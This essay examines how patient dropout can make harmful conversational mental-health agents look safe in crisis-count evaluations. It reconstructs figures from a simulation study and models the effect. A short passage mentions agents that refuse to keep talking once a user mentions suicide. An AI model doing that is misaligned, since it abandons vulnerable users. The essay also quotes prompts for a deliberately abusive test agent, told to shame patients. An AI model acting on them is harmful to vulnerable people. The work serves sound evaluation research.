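# Patient dropout as a hidden harm signal in evaluations of conversational mental-health agents

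## What safety evaluations of mental-health agents count, and what counts as dropout

Conversational mental-health agents are AI systems that people talk to for therapy or emotional support. Some companies build agents for that purpose, but many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or characters on entertainment platforms. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million adults and 5.4 million young people in the United States used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health in 2025. On the platform Character.AI, one persona called "Psychologist" had taken part in more than 91 million conversations by late 2025.

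Some users of mental-health agents are in danger, so researchers and developers test whether the agents make things worse. Many of these tests count crises, such as a patient saying that he intends to kill himself. A patient who has stopped talking to an agent can no longer tell it about a crisis, so an agent that drives patients away may have a lower count than one that keeps them. Steenstra and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation. The effect depends on what evaluators record and what they count as dropout.

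### Simulations and trials

Evaluators test agents in two main ways. In a simulation, the agent talks to simulated patients, which are language models given a history, diagnosis and state of mind to act out. Software can run hundreds of these conversations and log every message without harming real people. In a trial, researchers recruit real people, give some of them the agent, and compare their symptoms over several weeks with those of people who received something else. Only a trial shows what happens to actual patients. But trials are slow, and Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) point out in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* that using them as a first safety check on an unproven system raises ethical problems.

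Most automated tests are short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) describes benchmarks that mostly grade single replies, newer ones that tend to use five turns, and one, psychosis-bench, that runs for 12. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. Evaluators usually fix the number of turns in advance, so the simulated user cannot leave early. This keeps the comparison between agents even, but the test cannot identify an agent that real patients would have abandoned after the third message.

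### What evaluators record as harm

Harm measures fall into three kinds, and each depends on the patient still doing something.

A crisis event is a moment in a conversation when the patient voices immediate danger. Steenstra and colleagues look for clear suicidal intent, threats to an identifiable other person, and severe psychological decompensation, which includes losing contact with reality. A separate language model reads each patient message and the exchange just before it, then classifies whether the message contains a crisis. It was 93% accurate on 40 test statements. Because it relies on the patient's words, it can't detect a crisis if the patient has left the conversation or is unwilling to say what is wrong.

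Even patients who stay may be unwilling to disclose their risk. The clinicians Steenstra and Bickmore interviewed named concealment as one reason risk is hard to assess in real time, and Morrin et al. observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. A transcript in which a patient says little is therefore weak evidence of safety, and after a patient leaves there is no transcript to assess.

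Adverse outcomes are bad events in the patient's life, whether or not the patient mentions them to the agent. Steenstra and colleagues use a list of ten, including suicide, suicide attempts, self-injury, relapse into drinking and worsening relationships. In their simulation, these events happen between sessions. A language model plays the patient through the following week, writes a journal entry and selects which events plausibly occurred. In a trial, researchers have to learn of such events from the patient, someone close to the patient or health records.

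An evaluator can record an adverse outcome long after the patient's last conversation with the agent, but only if someone keeps tracking the patient. Steenstra and colleagues stopped simulating patients who had dropped out, so their data could not include a relapse two weeks later. For real users, Morrin et al. propose linking transcripts, with consent, to health records that show hospital admissions and self-harm. This could detect harm in people who had stopped using the agent and answering researchers.

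Dropout is one of the ten adverse outcomes, so a patient who quits is counted as having an adverse outcome but can't add to the count of crises after that. Steenstra and Bickmore had a clinical reason for treating dropout as a harm. The ten psychology professionals and one malpractice lawyer they interviewed placed early dropout among the more serious harms therapy can cause, alongside worsening symptoms and a rupture in the relationship with the therapist.

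The remaining measure is the change in symptom scores, which come from a standard questionnaire that the patient fills in at least twice. The PHQ-9, for example, asks about nine symptoms of depression and gives a total between 0 and 27. Trial patients who stop using the agent can still supply scores, as long as they keep answering the researchers. In the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, the simulated patient completes the questionnaire just before each session, so a patient who leaves for good after the first session has only one score, taken before the agent wrote anything.

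### Leaving a session, a treatment or a study

People use "dropout" loosely for several kinds of departure, which affect these measures differently.

- **Early session end** means leaving one conversation before it is finished. A woman closes the chat after ten minutes because the agent keeps repeating itself, and comes back the following week.
- **Dropout** means ending treatment for good before its planned end or before its goals are met. A man quits after two of eight weekly sessions, drinking as much as he did at the start.
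- **Loss to follow-up** means ceasing to supply study data. A student goes on talking to the agent every night but ignores the researchers' questionnaires.

Steenstra and colleagues treat ending a session early and dropping out as separate events. Their simulated patients can cut a session short, but they decide whether to leave treatment altogether during the simulated week that follows.

The distinction between dropout and loss to follow-up goes back to early research on internet-based treatment. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, separated "nonusage attrition", in which people stop using a program, from what he confusingly called "dropout attrition", meaning loss to follow-up. The two rates can differ widely. In a trial of MoodGYM, an online program for depression, 41 of 182 participants (22.5%) completed all five modules, yet researchers could still follow up 74.7% of the MoodGYM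 group after six weeks. Among casual visitors to the open website, 97 of 19,607 completed the program. Eysenbach attributed part of the difference in completion between the trial and the open website to research staff contacting and reminding trial participants.

In a trial of a mental-health agent, researchers may therefore have symptom scores for many people who have stopped using the agent, but no conversation logs from after they stopped. The reverse can also happen, as with the student who talks every night and answers no questionnaires. Eysenbach expected the two kinds of attrition to correlate in most studies, since people who lose interest in a program also tend to lose interest in answering questions about it. When a patient stops both using the agent and answering questionnaires, researchers lose the symptom scores as well as any sign of a crisis in the logs.

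### How researchers define dropout

Even for dropout from treatment, researchers disagree about which patients count as having dropped out. Hanevik, Røvik and colleagues (2023), in *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting*, group the usual definitions by whether they emphasise the number of sessions attended, leaving before recovery, or leaving without the therapist's agreement.

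Dropout can be defined as attending fewer than a set number of sessions. Sessions are easy to count, but the researcher has to choose the threshold, and a patient who recovers in three sessions may count as a dropout while one who attends twenty without any benefit counts as a completer. Defining dropout as leaving before recovery avoids this problem, provided that patients fill in symptom questionnaires often enough to show how they were doing when they left. To identify patients who left without agreement, researchers may look for a missed appointment after which the patient never returned, or ask the therapist whether treatment ended prematurely. The therapist may know things that attendance logs don't record, but may also be wrong or biased.

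The largest set of figures comes from *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012), which pooled 669 studies of human therapy with 83,834 clients. On average, 19.7% of clients dropped out, with rates in individual studies ranging from 0% to 74%. The average varied with the definition of dropout. It was 18.3% where dropout meant attending fewer than a set number of sessions, 18.4% where it meant not completing a treatment protocol, 24.4% where it meant that the client stopped attending, and 37.6% where the therapist decided who had dropped out. A 1993 review had found an average of 47%. Swift and Greenberg found no downward trend across the two decades of studies they pooled, and suspected that much of the gap between the two reviews came from the kinds of studies each included.

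Definitions based on recovery can give much higher dropout rates. *Using clinically significant change to identify premature termination* (Swift, Callahan and Levine, 2009) counted clients of a university training clinic as dropouts if they left before reaching clinically significant change, which requires a reliable improvement and a score in the normal range. By that definition, 77% dropped out, and the resulting classification agreed poorly with those from the other common definitions.

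Many researchers combine the criteria. Hanevik and colleagues set the threshold at six sessions in a Norwegian primary care service but exempted clients who had reached their goals and ended by agreement; 25.3% of 526 dropped out. In *Prevalence and prediction of dropout during depression treatment in routine outpatient care*, van Dijk, Deen and colleagues (2022) counted Dutch outpatients as dropouts only if they left after one to three sessions. They excluded patients whose questionnaire showed remission, whom they called "justified quitters", and reported a dropout rate of 14.5% of 987. Their definition did not count a patient who quit after the fifth session without improving.

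A dropout rate of about one in five is a fair summary of human therapy but a poor benchmark for any particular agent. Swift and Greenberg left out studies devoted to drug or alcohol problems, whereas the patients that Steenstra and colleagues simulated all have alcohol use disorder. Definitions of dropout from human therapy are also hard to apply to chatbots. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot usually hasn't agreed to a set number of sessions, and no therapist is there to judge whether they stopped too early. The logs show only that the messages stopped. Steenstra and colleagues could define dropout as ceasing therapy before its goals are met because they had scheduled four weekly sessions and had a language model decide each week whether each patient gave up.

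### One group of patients, five definitions

Swift and Greenberg compared studies that differed in more than their definition of dropout. For example, therapist judgment may have been used more often in ordinary clinics, where dropout is higher anyway. Applying several definitions to the same patients is a cleaner test. *Defining and reporting treatment dropout in blended therapy for mental health* (Eicher, Fenski and colleagues, 2026) did this for blended therapy, which combines in-person sessions with digital exercises. Its scoping review of how the field defines dropout found 14 studies with an explicit definition. Some definitions covered only in-person sessions, one covered only the digital part, and most covered some combination, with completion thresholds from 50% to 100%.

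Eicher and colleagues condensed these into five definitions and applied them to 147 patients from a German trial. For each definition, they made six comparisons between dropouts and completers, covering depression, anxiety and satisfaction with life at the start and after six months. The depression scores below run from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning more severe depression.

| Who counts as a dropout | Dropout rate | Completers | Patients who fit neither group | Mean depression score at the start (dropouts / completers) | Significant differences, out of six |
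|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist reports that therapy ended earlier than planned | 67.3% | 48 | 0% | 12.8 / 11.2 | 0 |
| Patient did not finish all assigned digital content | 91.8% | 9 | 2.0% | 12.5 / 8.9 | 0 |
| Therapist reports early end, and under 100% of digital content done | 61.9% | 4 | 35.4% | 13.0 / 8.5 | 0 |
| Therapist reports early end, and under 75% done | 55.8% | 9 | 38.1% | 12.7 / 7.2 | 5 |
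| Therapist reports early end, and under 50% done | 48.3% | 17 | 40.1% | 12.8 / 9.2 | 5 |

The rates are not typical of blended therapy, because most of the 583 patients in that arm of the trial were still in treatment when data collection ended, and Eicher and colleagues could use only those who had already finished or quit. The comparison between definitions is still useful. Dropouts were more ill than completers on average under all five definitions, but the difference was statistically significant only under the 75% and 50% thresholds.

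The scores in the table suggest why. Dropouts look almost identical under every definition, with a starting score close to 13, but the completers change with the definition. The combined definitions leave out every patient who met one criterion and missed the other, such as someone who finished therapy as planned but skipped most of the exercises. They therefore compare clear dropouts with a small group of diligent completers who were less depressed to begin with. With only 4 to 17 completers under these definitions, the significance tests could easily miss a real difference or find a false one. The therapists' question was also flawed, since it counted patients as dropouts even when therapy ended early because they had recovered. Eicher and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition, report dropout from each part of the treatment separately, and record when patients left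 and how their symptoms were developing.

### Exposure

However an evaluator defines dropout, a patient's departure shortens the time in which a crisis could be observed and recorded. This time is the patient's exposure, and it can be measured in turns, sessions or weeks. Ten patients who each attend four sessions give an evaluator 40 sessions in which to record a crisis, while ten who all leave after the first give only 10. A bare count of crises does not account for this difference, so when many patients have left, a low count may reflect shorter observation rather than a lower risk of crisis.

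## Simulated patients who can quit, and the harmful agent with almost no recorded crises

In a February 2026 paper, Steenstra and colleagues expected much of the harm from bad therapy to build up slowly and appear only after a session had ended, so they also simulated patients' lives between sessions. Their simulated patients can cut a session short, quit treatment or die by suicide, which means an agent that treats them badly can lose them. One agent in the test had instructions to treat patients very badly. It lost all of them after a single session, yet the software recorded fewer self-harm crises for it than for any other agent.

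### Thirty patients for every agent

Steenstra and colleagues based their simulated patients, who all have alcohol use disorder, on five types of alcohol dependence that Moss, Chen and Yi had found in survey data from 1,484 people. They wrote three versions of each type, differing in readiness to change: one patient sees no problem with his drinking, one is thinking about cutting down, and one has already started. Each of the 15 personas has an age, a job, a drinking history, other disorders and a living situation.

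A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same persona produces a different conversation each time. The researchers ran common patient types more often to match the real-world mix.

| Type | Typical features | Share of people with alcohol dependence | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Adult | Early onset, few other disorders | 31.5% | 9 |
| Functional | Later onset, stable circumstances | 19.4% | 6 |
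| Intermediate Familial | Family history, mood disorders | 18.8% | 6 |
| Young Antisocial | Very early onset, antisocial traits | 21.1% | 6 |
| Chronic Severe | Most other disorders, worst functioning | 9.2% | 3 |

Each agent therefore treated 30 patients, with four weekly sessions planned per patient. A session could have up to 96 messages, 48 each from the agent and the patient, which is about the usual length for motivational interviewing. In this style of therapy, common in alcohol treatment, the therapist asks open questions and reflects the answers back so that patients give their own reasons for changing.

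Four of the six conditions were ordinary agents:

- **ChatGPT Basic** was a GPT-5 chat model with an instruction about the length of its replies and nothing else. This is roughly what people get when they open ChatGPT and start talking about their drinking.
- **Character.AI** was the platform's popular "Psychologist" persona.
- **ChatGPT MI** was the same GPT-5 model with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing and for handling a crisis.
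- **Gemini MI** was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with those same instructions.

For the fifth condition, the harmful agent, Steenstra and colleagues reversed clinical guidelines for treating alcohol use disorder. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to "never show empathy", to "evoke shame or guilt", and to tell patients that they were selfish and would never change. They included this agent only to test whether the evaluation could distinguish malpractice from treatment.

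In the last condition, the simulated patients had no agent and instead read *Rethinking Drinking*, a booklet from the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, which the researchers had divided into pieces to match the turns of a conversation. After each piece, the patients wrote down what they were thinking. A crisis event in this group is therefore a private thought, whereas in the other groups it is something the patient chose to tell the agent.

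### How a simulated patient reacts

Gemini 2.5 Pro plays every patient. Steenstra and colleagues chose it for its reasoning and because they could adjust its safety filters, which would otherwise have blocked talk of suicide and self-harm. The model keeps a score from 1 to 5 for each of ten psychological states:

- hopelessness
- negative beliefs about oneself, such as "I am worthless"
- preoccupation with alcohol
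- belief in one's ability to stay sober
- tolerance of distress
- craving
- motivation
- ambivalence about change
- the sense of being a burden to others
- the sense of not belonging anywhere

The scores start at values that suit the persona and change as the agent talks. When a message from the agent arrives, the model goes through five steps before it replies:

1. It interprets the message in light of the patient's beliefs, wishes and memory of the conversation. A man who thinks his suffering is permanent may hear the advice to stop drinking altogether as an impossible demand.
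2. It updates the ten scores. His hopelessness might rise from 4 to 5.
3. It writes a short explanation for the change, for instance that the therapist ignored how hard he finds this.
4. It picks a way of coping with the emotion. He might change the subject, vent, distance himself or hide what he feels.
5. It writes the reply, such as "Easier said than done..."

The agent receives only the patient's reply. Evaluators also see the scores, which can show a patient becoming more hopeless while he talks about something else. The crisis detector does not use those scores, so it misses a patient who becomes desperate and hides it.

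The detector's 40 test statements were Reddit posts, ten for each of the three kinds of crisis and ten without one. It labelled all the posts about suicide and violence correctly, but labelled three of the ten about psychosis as "no crisis". It raised no false alarms, although Steenstra and colleagues describe the results as showing a slight tendency towards them. Since all the missed crises involved psychosis, they are no reason to distrust the counts of self-harm crises.

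The language model that simulates the week after each session receives the persona, the ten scores, the transcripts of all sessions so far and a record of earlier adverse outcomes. It writes the journal, chooses the adverse outcomes, updates the scores and records how much the patient blames each outcome on the therapist, the treatment in general, himself or outside circumstances. A patient's simulation ends if he drops out or dies by suicide.

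### Reconstructing the counts from session 1

The study planned 720 sessions, with six conditions, 30 patients per condition and four sessions per patient. Only 369 took place because many patients dropped out or died. The harmful agent had only 30 sessions because all its patients left after session 1. Patients in the other five conditions completed 339 of 600 planned sessions, or about 2.3 each.

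Because there were no later sessions to analyze, Steenstra and colleagues compared the harmful agent with the others on session 1 and the simulated week after it. They compared events such as crises and dropouts using Poisson regression, a standard method for count data. They published the coefficients and p-values but not the counts. Readers can work backwards to the counts because each coefficient is the natural logarithm of a ratio between two of them.

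ChatGPT Basic has a dropout coefficient of −0.57, which means it had e^−0.57 ≈ 0.566 times as many dropouts as the harmful agent. The harmful agent had 30 dropouts, so ChatGPT Basic had 0.566 × 30 ≈ 17.

The harmful agent's count of self-harm crises is missing, but it can be inferred from the p-values. Character.AI has a coefficient of 2.48, and e^2.48 is 11.9, so it had about 12 times as many crises as the harmful agent. The counts could be 12 and 1, or 24 and 2. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two counts, a and b, is √(1/a + 1/b). For 12 and 1 this is 1.04, which gives the published p-value of .017. For 24 and 2 the p-value would be below .001. The harmful agent must therefore have had one self-harm crisis.

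The table gives this method's results. All counts in it are reconstructed from the published coefficients and p-values, except the harmful agent's 30 dropouts, which Steenstra and colleagues state in words.

| Condition (30 patients each) | Self-harm crisis events in session 1 | Dropouts in the week after | Suicides in the week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Basic | 23 | 17 | 2 |
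| Character.AI | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini MI | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT MI | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Booklet | 16 | 2 | 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at the first column would pick the harmful agent as the safest of the six, by a wide margin. In that column, the harmful agent differs significantly from each of the other five. It also had no recorded cases of psychological decompensation. Steenstra and colleagues call the result paradoxical and attribute it to patients leaving before they could voice a crisis.

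The harmful agent did poorly on the other measurements from session 1. It lost more patients than any other condition, and a language model that graded the transcripts scored it far below the others on empathy and motivational interviewing. Patients rated their sessions with it significantly lower than sessions with any of the four ordinary agents. It also came last on a longer questionnaire about the therapeutic alliance, although only its difference from Character.AI was significant.

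The harmful agent's patients also had the most adverse outcomes, and ChatGPT Basic's had about 27% fewer. Judging by the p-values, the total for the harmful agent's 30 patients was roughly 195, including dropouts. Without dropouts it would be about 165, still higher than for any other condition. Reporting any of these measures next to the crisis count would have alerted readers to a problem.

The detector checks each message separately, so one patient in a long crisis can produce several crisis events, and the 23 events under ChatGPT Basic may come from far fewer than 23 patients. The 30 runs also reuse 15 personas, so they are not 30 independent patients. Poisson regression doesn't account for either problem and probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. The harmful agent's count is still much lower than the other five, which range from 12 to 23.

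More dropout did not always go with fewer crises. Among the five conditions other than the harmful agent, ChatGPT Basic had the most dropouts and the most crises, while the booklet had hardly any dropouts and an average number of crises. The misleadingly low crisis count comes from one extreme agent, so it shows that a crisis count can fail badly but gives little evidence of how often this would happen with agents that companies sell.

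### A patient who both dropped out and died

The harmful agent's row adds up to 31 departures from 30 patients, so at least one patient must appear under both dropout and suicide. Rounding does not explain the extra departure, because a base of 29 dropouts would not reproduce the published coefficients. The most likely reason is that the language model can select more than one outcome from a list of ten adverse outcomes, and it may record a suicide as a dropout too because the patient has stopped attending.

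The one double entry doesn't affect the comparison, but it means that the dropout count includes a dead patient. Readers would normally take "dropouts" to mean living people who have had enough of the agent. Anyone who wanted to treat dropout as milder than suicide would first have to separate the two. Evaluators can avoid this problem by recording only one reason for the end of each treatment.

### Whether the quitting is believable

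Steenstra and colleagues argue that their method is useful even if the simulated patients are not perfectly realistic, because an agent that encourages a simulated patient's delusions might do the same to a real person. This is a good argument for findings about what the agent writes, but it doesn't apply to dropout, because quitting is something the patient does. If simulated patients quit for reasons that real patients don't have, we can't learn anything about the agent from the dropout count.

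The best evidence of realism comes from six professionals and three graduate students who knew about treating substance use disorders. Each read three or four cases from a sample of 30 first sessions. A case consisted of the persona, the transcript, the patient's inner states, the journal for the following week and the adverse outcomes. The nine raters then scored statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

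Evaluators' ratings averaged 3.77 overall. The statement that the patient could pass for a real one scored lowest, at 3.47. The statement that the journal and the adverse outcomes made clinical sense scored highest, at 4.27, and this part of the simulation determines who drops out. Some evaluators found the dialogue overwrought, and one compared it to "a dramatic Disney movie", but they liked the journals. One laughed at a patient who wrote that he had got drunk because the therapist told him to.

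The evaluators also found it reasonable for simulated patients to quit sessions with the hostile agent. One asked, "why wait in a therapy session when you're just getting absolutely attacked?"

These ratings are evidence that individual departures look plausible, but much weaker evidence of how often patients should leave. An evaluator who reads one case can judge whether that patient might have quit after that session, but not whether 17 out of 30 is the right number for ChatGPT Basic. There were 30 cases and 30 sets of ratings, so each case apparently had a single reader, and there is no way to check whether two clinicians would have agreed. Steenstra and colleagues did not compare their dropout rates with those of real patients using the same agents.

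A second check is less relevant to quitting. The researchers had the personas fill in standard clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the scores they had assigned. The two correlated very closely for hopelessness (0.97) and motivation (0.92), and less closely for ambivalence about change (0.72). But the model was given the persona's description and scores when it answered, so the check shows that the model can turn "hopelessness: 5" into the answers of a hopeless person. It doesn't test whether hopeless people then leave treatment.

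Simulated patients quit when they are harmed because the simulation is designed that way. Steenstra and colleagues link each adverse outcome to the states that should predict it. For dropout, these are hopelessness, ambivalence, low motivation and little belief in one's ability to stay sober. The links are reasonable and come from clinical theory, but they partly determine the result in advance. The harmful agent is instructed to tell patients that they have no willpower and will never change. This almost directly targets the states that lead to dropout, so it would have been surprising if many patients had stayed.

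The same design links dropout to crisis, because hopelessness also predicts suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicide in the simulation. An agent that makes its patients more hopeless therefore makes them more likely to be in danger and to leave. Real patients may follow this pattern too, but the simulation can't be evidence that they do, because the pattern is part of its design.

The list of predictors also leaves out ordinary reasons for stopping, such as boredom or feeling better. The language model reads the whole transcript and could still take such reasons into account, but nothing in the design prompts it to.

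The simulation seems to produce too many adverse outcomes in general. The estimated 195 for the harmful agent work out to six or seven per patient in one week. By the same calculation, the patients who spent one session reading a government booklet had about 130, or more than four each. The booklet is unlikely to have caused so many. These patients have serious problems to begin with, but the more likely cause is the wording of the task. A language model given a list of ten misfortunes and told to pick those that plausibly happened will tend to pick several. Dropout is one of the ten, so the same tendency may have raised every agent's dropout count.

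Of the 120 patients with ordinary agents, 50 (42%) left after one session. This seems high compared with the average dropout rate of about 20% that Swift and Greenberg found across whole courses of human therapy, although their review excluded studies devoted to alcohol problems.

Steenstra and colleagues note that people with milder alcohol problems often stop motivational interviewing after one or two sessions, however good the care was, some because they have got what they came for. Counting every such departure as harm penalises an agent for treating realistic patients. This could apply to a good share of those 50 dropouts, since half of the 30 runs involve Young Adult or Functional drinkers, who tend to have few other disorders or fairly stable lives. But it can hardly explain why all of the harmful agent's patients dropped out, including the Chronic Severe ones.

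A simulation that stopped after one session would have made the booklet look much better at keeping patients than it was. Only two booklet readers left after the first session, but by the end of the four weeks the five remaining conditions no longer differed significantly in dropout, so some booklet readers must have left later.

An opposite objection is that simulated patients may stay with agents that real people would abandon, because language models may find one another's writing unusually persuasive. Steenstra and colleagues accept this possibility but note that some of their simulated patients were openly rude about talking to a machine. They also warn that a simulated patient may grow more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. This is less likely over four short sessions, but in a simulation of several months, dropouts might disappear simply because the patients had become too agreeable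 to quit.

The evidence supports only limited conclusions from the dropout counts. It is plausible that patients abandon an agent that insults them, and the gap between 30 dropouts and 17 or fewer is large enough to remain even if the counts contain considerable error. The smaller gaps, such as 13 for Character.AI against 8 for ChatGPT MI, depend on how readily one language model picks an item from a list.

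### Simulators whose patients stay

Most other simulators could not have produced this result, because their patients have no way to leave or no reason to. Many simulated patients are too cooperative. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern called "counselor-following", in which a simulated client objects for a few turns and then goes along with whatever the counsellor suggests. The agent then appears to be making progress when the client is only complying. This is a serious flaw for studying dropout, since a client who agrees with everything would never quit.

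*PatientAct* (2026) gives examples from two earlier simulators that talked to the same therapist. One client was supposed to see no problem with his behaviour but cooperated with every remark. When he ran out of things to say, the session turned into repeated thank-yous and goodbyes. Another client revealed so much so early that she became exhausted and asked for a break. In the simulator that *PatientAct* proposes, the client holds back difficult material until the therapist has earned their trust. This makes silence and reluctance more realistic, but holding material back is different from dropping out of therapy.

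Other researchers have built more resistant clients. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a client model specifically to resist, and counselling agents set off resistance at rates of 39% to 52%. Testing how an agent handles an unwilling client is useful, but if the client stays whatever happens, the test can't show whether a client free to leave would have quit.

In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) model the relationship between client and counsellor in more detail. Their simulator, ALLY, gives each client a hidden state that tracks the therapeutic alliance, which certain moves by the counsellor can damage. For example, a client who expects people to judge him may feel hurt when the counsellor keeps pressing for details. He then withdraws or becomes confrontational, and opens up again only if the counsellor notices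 and repairs the damage. Twenty licensed therapists rated these episodes between 3.52 and 3.72 out of 5 for plausibility and appropriateness, similar to the overall score of Steenstra and colleagues' patients.

In ALLY, "withdrawal" means short answers and a loss of interest. The client can't end the session. A session stops when the counsellor finishes the treatment plan, when the two reach 40 exchanges, or when either of them can't produce a reply that passes a safety check. Counsellors completed the plan in 223 of 228 sessions.

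Chai and colleagues also ran a version in which the counsellor never repaired the relationship. Clients could not leave, so this version could not show how many of them such a counsellor would lose. The damage appeared only in a language model's ratings of the counsellor, which fell from 4.84 to 4.22 on a scale that goes up to 6.

Qin and colleagues' simulator comes closer to recording departures. It tracks the client's mood on a scale from 0 to 100. If the counsellor confirms one of the client's fears, the mood falls and the client starts to resist. At an extremely low score, the client is instructed to end the conversation. Specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy agreed with the direction of the mood changes 74% to 81% of the time, depending on which language model played the client.

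What happens next largely hides those departures. The software generates each conversation up to a fixed number of turns. A second language model then reads the whole transcript and decides where it should have ended. Its instructions for resistant clients list several possible reasons to cut:

- the client has accepted some advice or feels better
- the client wants to stop
- the conversation is going in circles
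- the client's mood has fallen below 10
- the conversation has reached 30 turns

This removes pages of repeated farewells, but it leaves a shorter transcript whether the client was satisfied or disgusted. The second model gives a reason for each cut, so a researcher could count the clients who wanted to get away. But the main evaluation measures only how often clients resist, how specific the conversation is and how well the counsellor responds.

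Its figures for resistance suggest that counting early session ends would be worthwhile. With a counselling model called MeChat, 67% of the resistant clients' turns contained open resistance, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. A real person who objects that often may well leave. But because each client has only one session, the count could not show whether a client who left would have come back a week later.

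Some simulated patients are written to quit. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes 30 simulated patients for students learning to be therapists. One of them, Peter, is a 21-year-old who is in therapy at his parents' request. After a few sessions he decides to end it, and he listens politely to the student without changing his mind. Peter is useful for practising how to say goodbye to a patient, but he would be useless for comparing agents because he would leave however good the agent was.

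A simulation can show dropout as a possible effect of the agent only if it includes a later session that the patient can miss and makes attendance depend on how the agent has behaved. The simulation by Steenstra and colleagues does both. ALLY does neither, and Qin and colleagues' simulator lets the client leave in response to the agent but has no second session.

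## How leaving early lowers the crisis count

A patient can be in serious danger without adding to an agent's crisis count. An evaluator records a crisis only if the patient:

1. is still in treatment when the session takes place
2. is still in the conversation
3. is in crisis
4. says so
5. says it in words that the detector recognises

Each of these has a probability, given that the conditions above it hold. Multiplying the five gives the chance that a patient has a recorded crisis in a given session. Adding up these products over all sessions, and multiplying by the number of patients, gives the expected count:

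E = N × Σ (t × c × k × v × d)

N is the number of patients, and the sum runs over the sessions. The other letters are the probabilities that a patient is in treatment (t), is in the conversation (c), is in crisis (k) and voices it (v), and that the detector detects it (d). The formula counts at most one crisis per patient per session, although a detector that checks every message can count several.

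A harmful agent should raise the chance that a patient is in crisis. But it can also lower the other four probabilities, and if they fall by more than the chance of crisis rises, its crisis count will be lower than a better agent's.

Patients who feel worse after a session may not come back for the next one, and patients whom the agent attacks may leave mid-session. An agent can also cut a conversation short without being hostile, for example by refusing to go on once the user mentions suicide. Morrin et al. compare this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how people experience such refusals, a mental health professional warned that a user might conclude "the AI is giving up on me". If the user then closes the chat, the evaluator has no further messages to check for a crisis.

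Patients who stay may not confide in an agent that insults or lectures them. When they do disclose a crisis, the detector can miss it. The detector that Steenstra and colleagues built missed some statements of psychosis but none of suicidal intent, so an agent that drives patients into psychosis would get a lower count than one that makes the same number suicidal. Steenstra and colleagues also didn't test it on replies to insults, where a detector might mistake a bitter "fine, I'll drink myself to death" for sarcasm.

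Even the chance of crisis can fall among the patients who remain, if the most vulnerable have already left.

### A more dangerous agent with fewer crises

Suppose agents A and B each treat 100 patients and plan four sessions with each. In every session they attend, A's patients have a 20% chance of a crisis and B's have a 10% chance. After each session, 80% of A's remaining patients quit, compared with 5% of B's. To isolate the effect of dropout, assume that patients finish every session they start and voice every crisis, and that the detector catches every one.

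| Session | A: patients attending | A: expected crises | B: patients attending | B: expected crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.0 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 90.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 8.6 |
| Total | 124.8 | 25.0 | 371.0 | 37.1 |

The evaluator records about 25 crises for A and about 37 for B, although A is twice as dangerous per session. B's count is still higher if the evaluator instead counts patients who had at least one crisis.

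The condition for this reversal is simple. Let p be the chance of a crisis per attended session and L the average number of sessions a patient attends. The expected count is N × p × L, so with equal numbers of patients A has the lower count whenever

p(A) / p(B) < L(B) / L(A)

If a fraction r of patients stays after each session, the average patient attends L = 1 + r + r² + r³ of four planned sessions. This gives 1.25 sessions for A, where r is 0.20, and 3.71 for B, where r is 0.95. B's patients attend about three times as many sessions as A's, but A is only twice as dangerous per session, so A has the lower crisis count. The counts would match if A were about three times as dangerous per session.

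With the same crisis risks, A's count falls below B's once A loses just over half of its remaining patients after each session, a less extreme dropout rate than 80%. In the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, ChatGPT Basic lost 17 of its 30 patients after the first session.

A longer study makes the problem worse. After one session, A has 20 expected crises and B has 10, which correctly ranks A as more harmful. After two sessions A still has more, 24 to 19.5, but after three B has more. A's patients attend at most 1.25 sessions on average, however many the evaluator schedules, so A's expected count can never exceed 25, while B's keeps growing. Adding sessions to catch harm that builds up slowly therefore makes A look increasingly safe compared with B.

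### Why dropout cannot explain the first session

Dropout could well lower the crisis count over several weeks, as the example shows. Steenstra and colleagues say this happened with the harmful agent, whose patients dropped out before they could voice a crisis. But their comparison covers only session 1, in which that agent had one self-harm crisis. All 30 patients in every condition started that session, and dropout came only in the following week, so it cannot have lowered the count.

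There are three other likely explanations.

Patients may have left the session early. The simulation allowed this, and it happened in some of the hostile sessions that clinicians reviewed. If this is what Steenstra and colleagues mean by dropping out, they may be right that it lowered the harmful agent's crisis count, but the sessions would have to be very short. The other five conditions averaged about 16 self-harm crises. If every message were equally likely to contain a crisis, and patients in those conditions used all 48 of their messages, the harmful agent's patients would have sent only about three each.

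Patients may have stayed somewhat longer than that. Crises often emerge gradually over a conversation, so leaving after ten messages could remove most of the risk of a recorded crisis. A patient who voices a crisis and then leaves also produces only one crisis event, while a patient who stays to talk about it can produce several. Chance could also explain a count as low as one. An agent with an expected count of five would record one crisis or none about 4% of the time, so sessions of around 15 patient messages are just about compatible with the result.

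**Patients may have hidden their distress.** The simulated patients can suppress what they feel, so a patient's hopelessness score could rise while his messages gave no sign of it. One clinician read a case in which the patient attempted suicide after a harmful session. The patient may have been in danger during the session and kept quiet, or he may have become suicidal later in the week.

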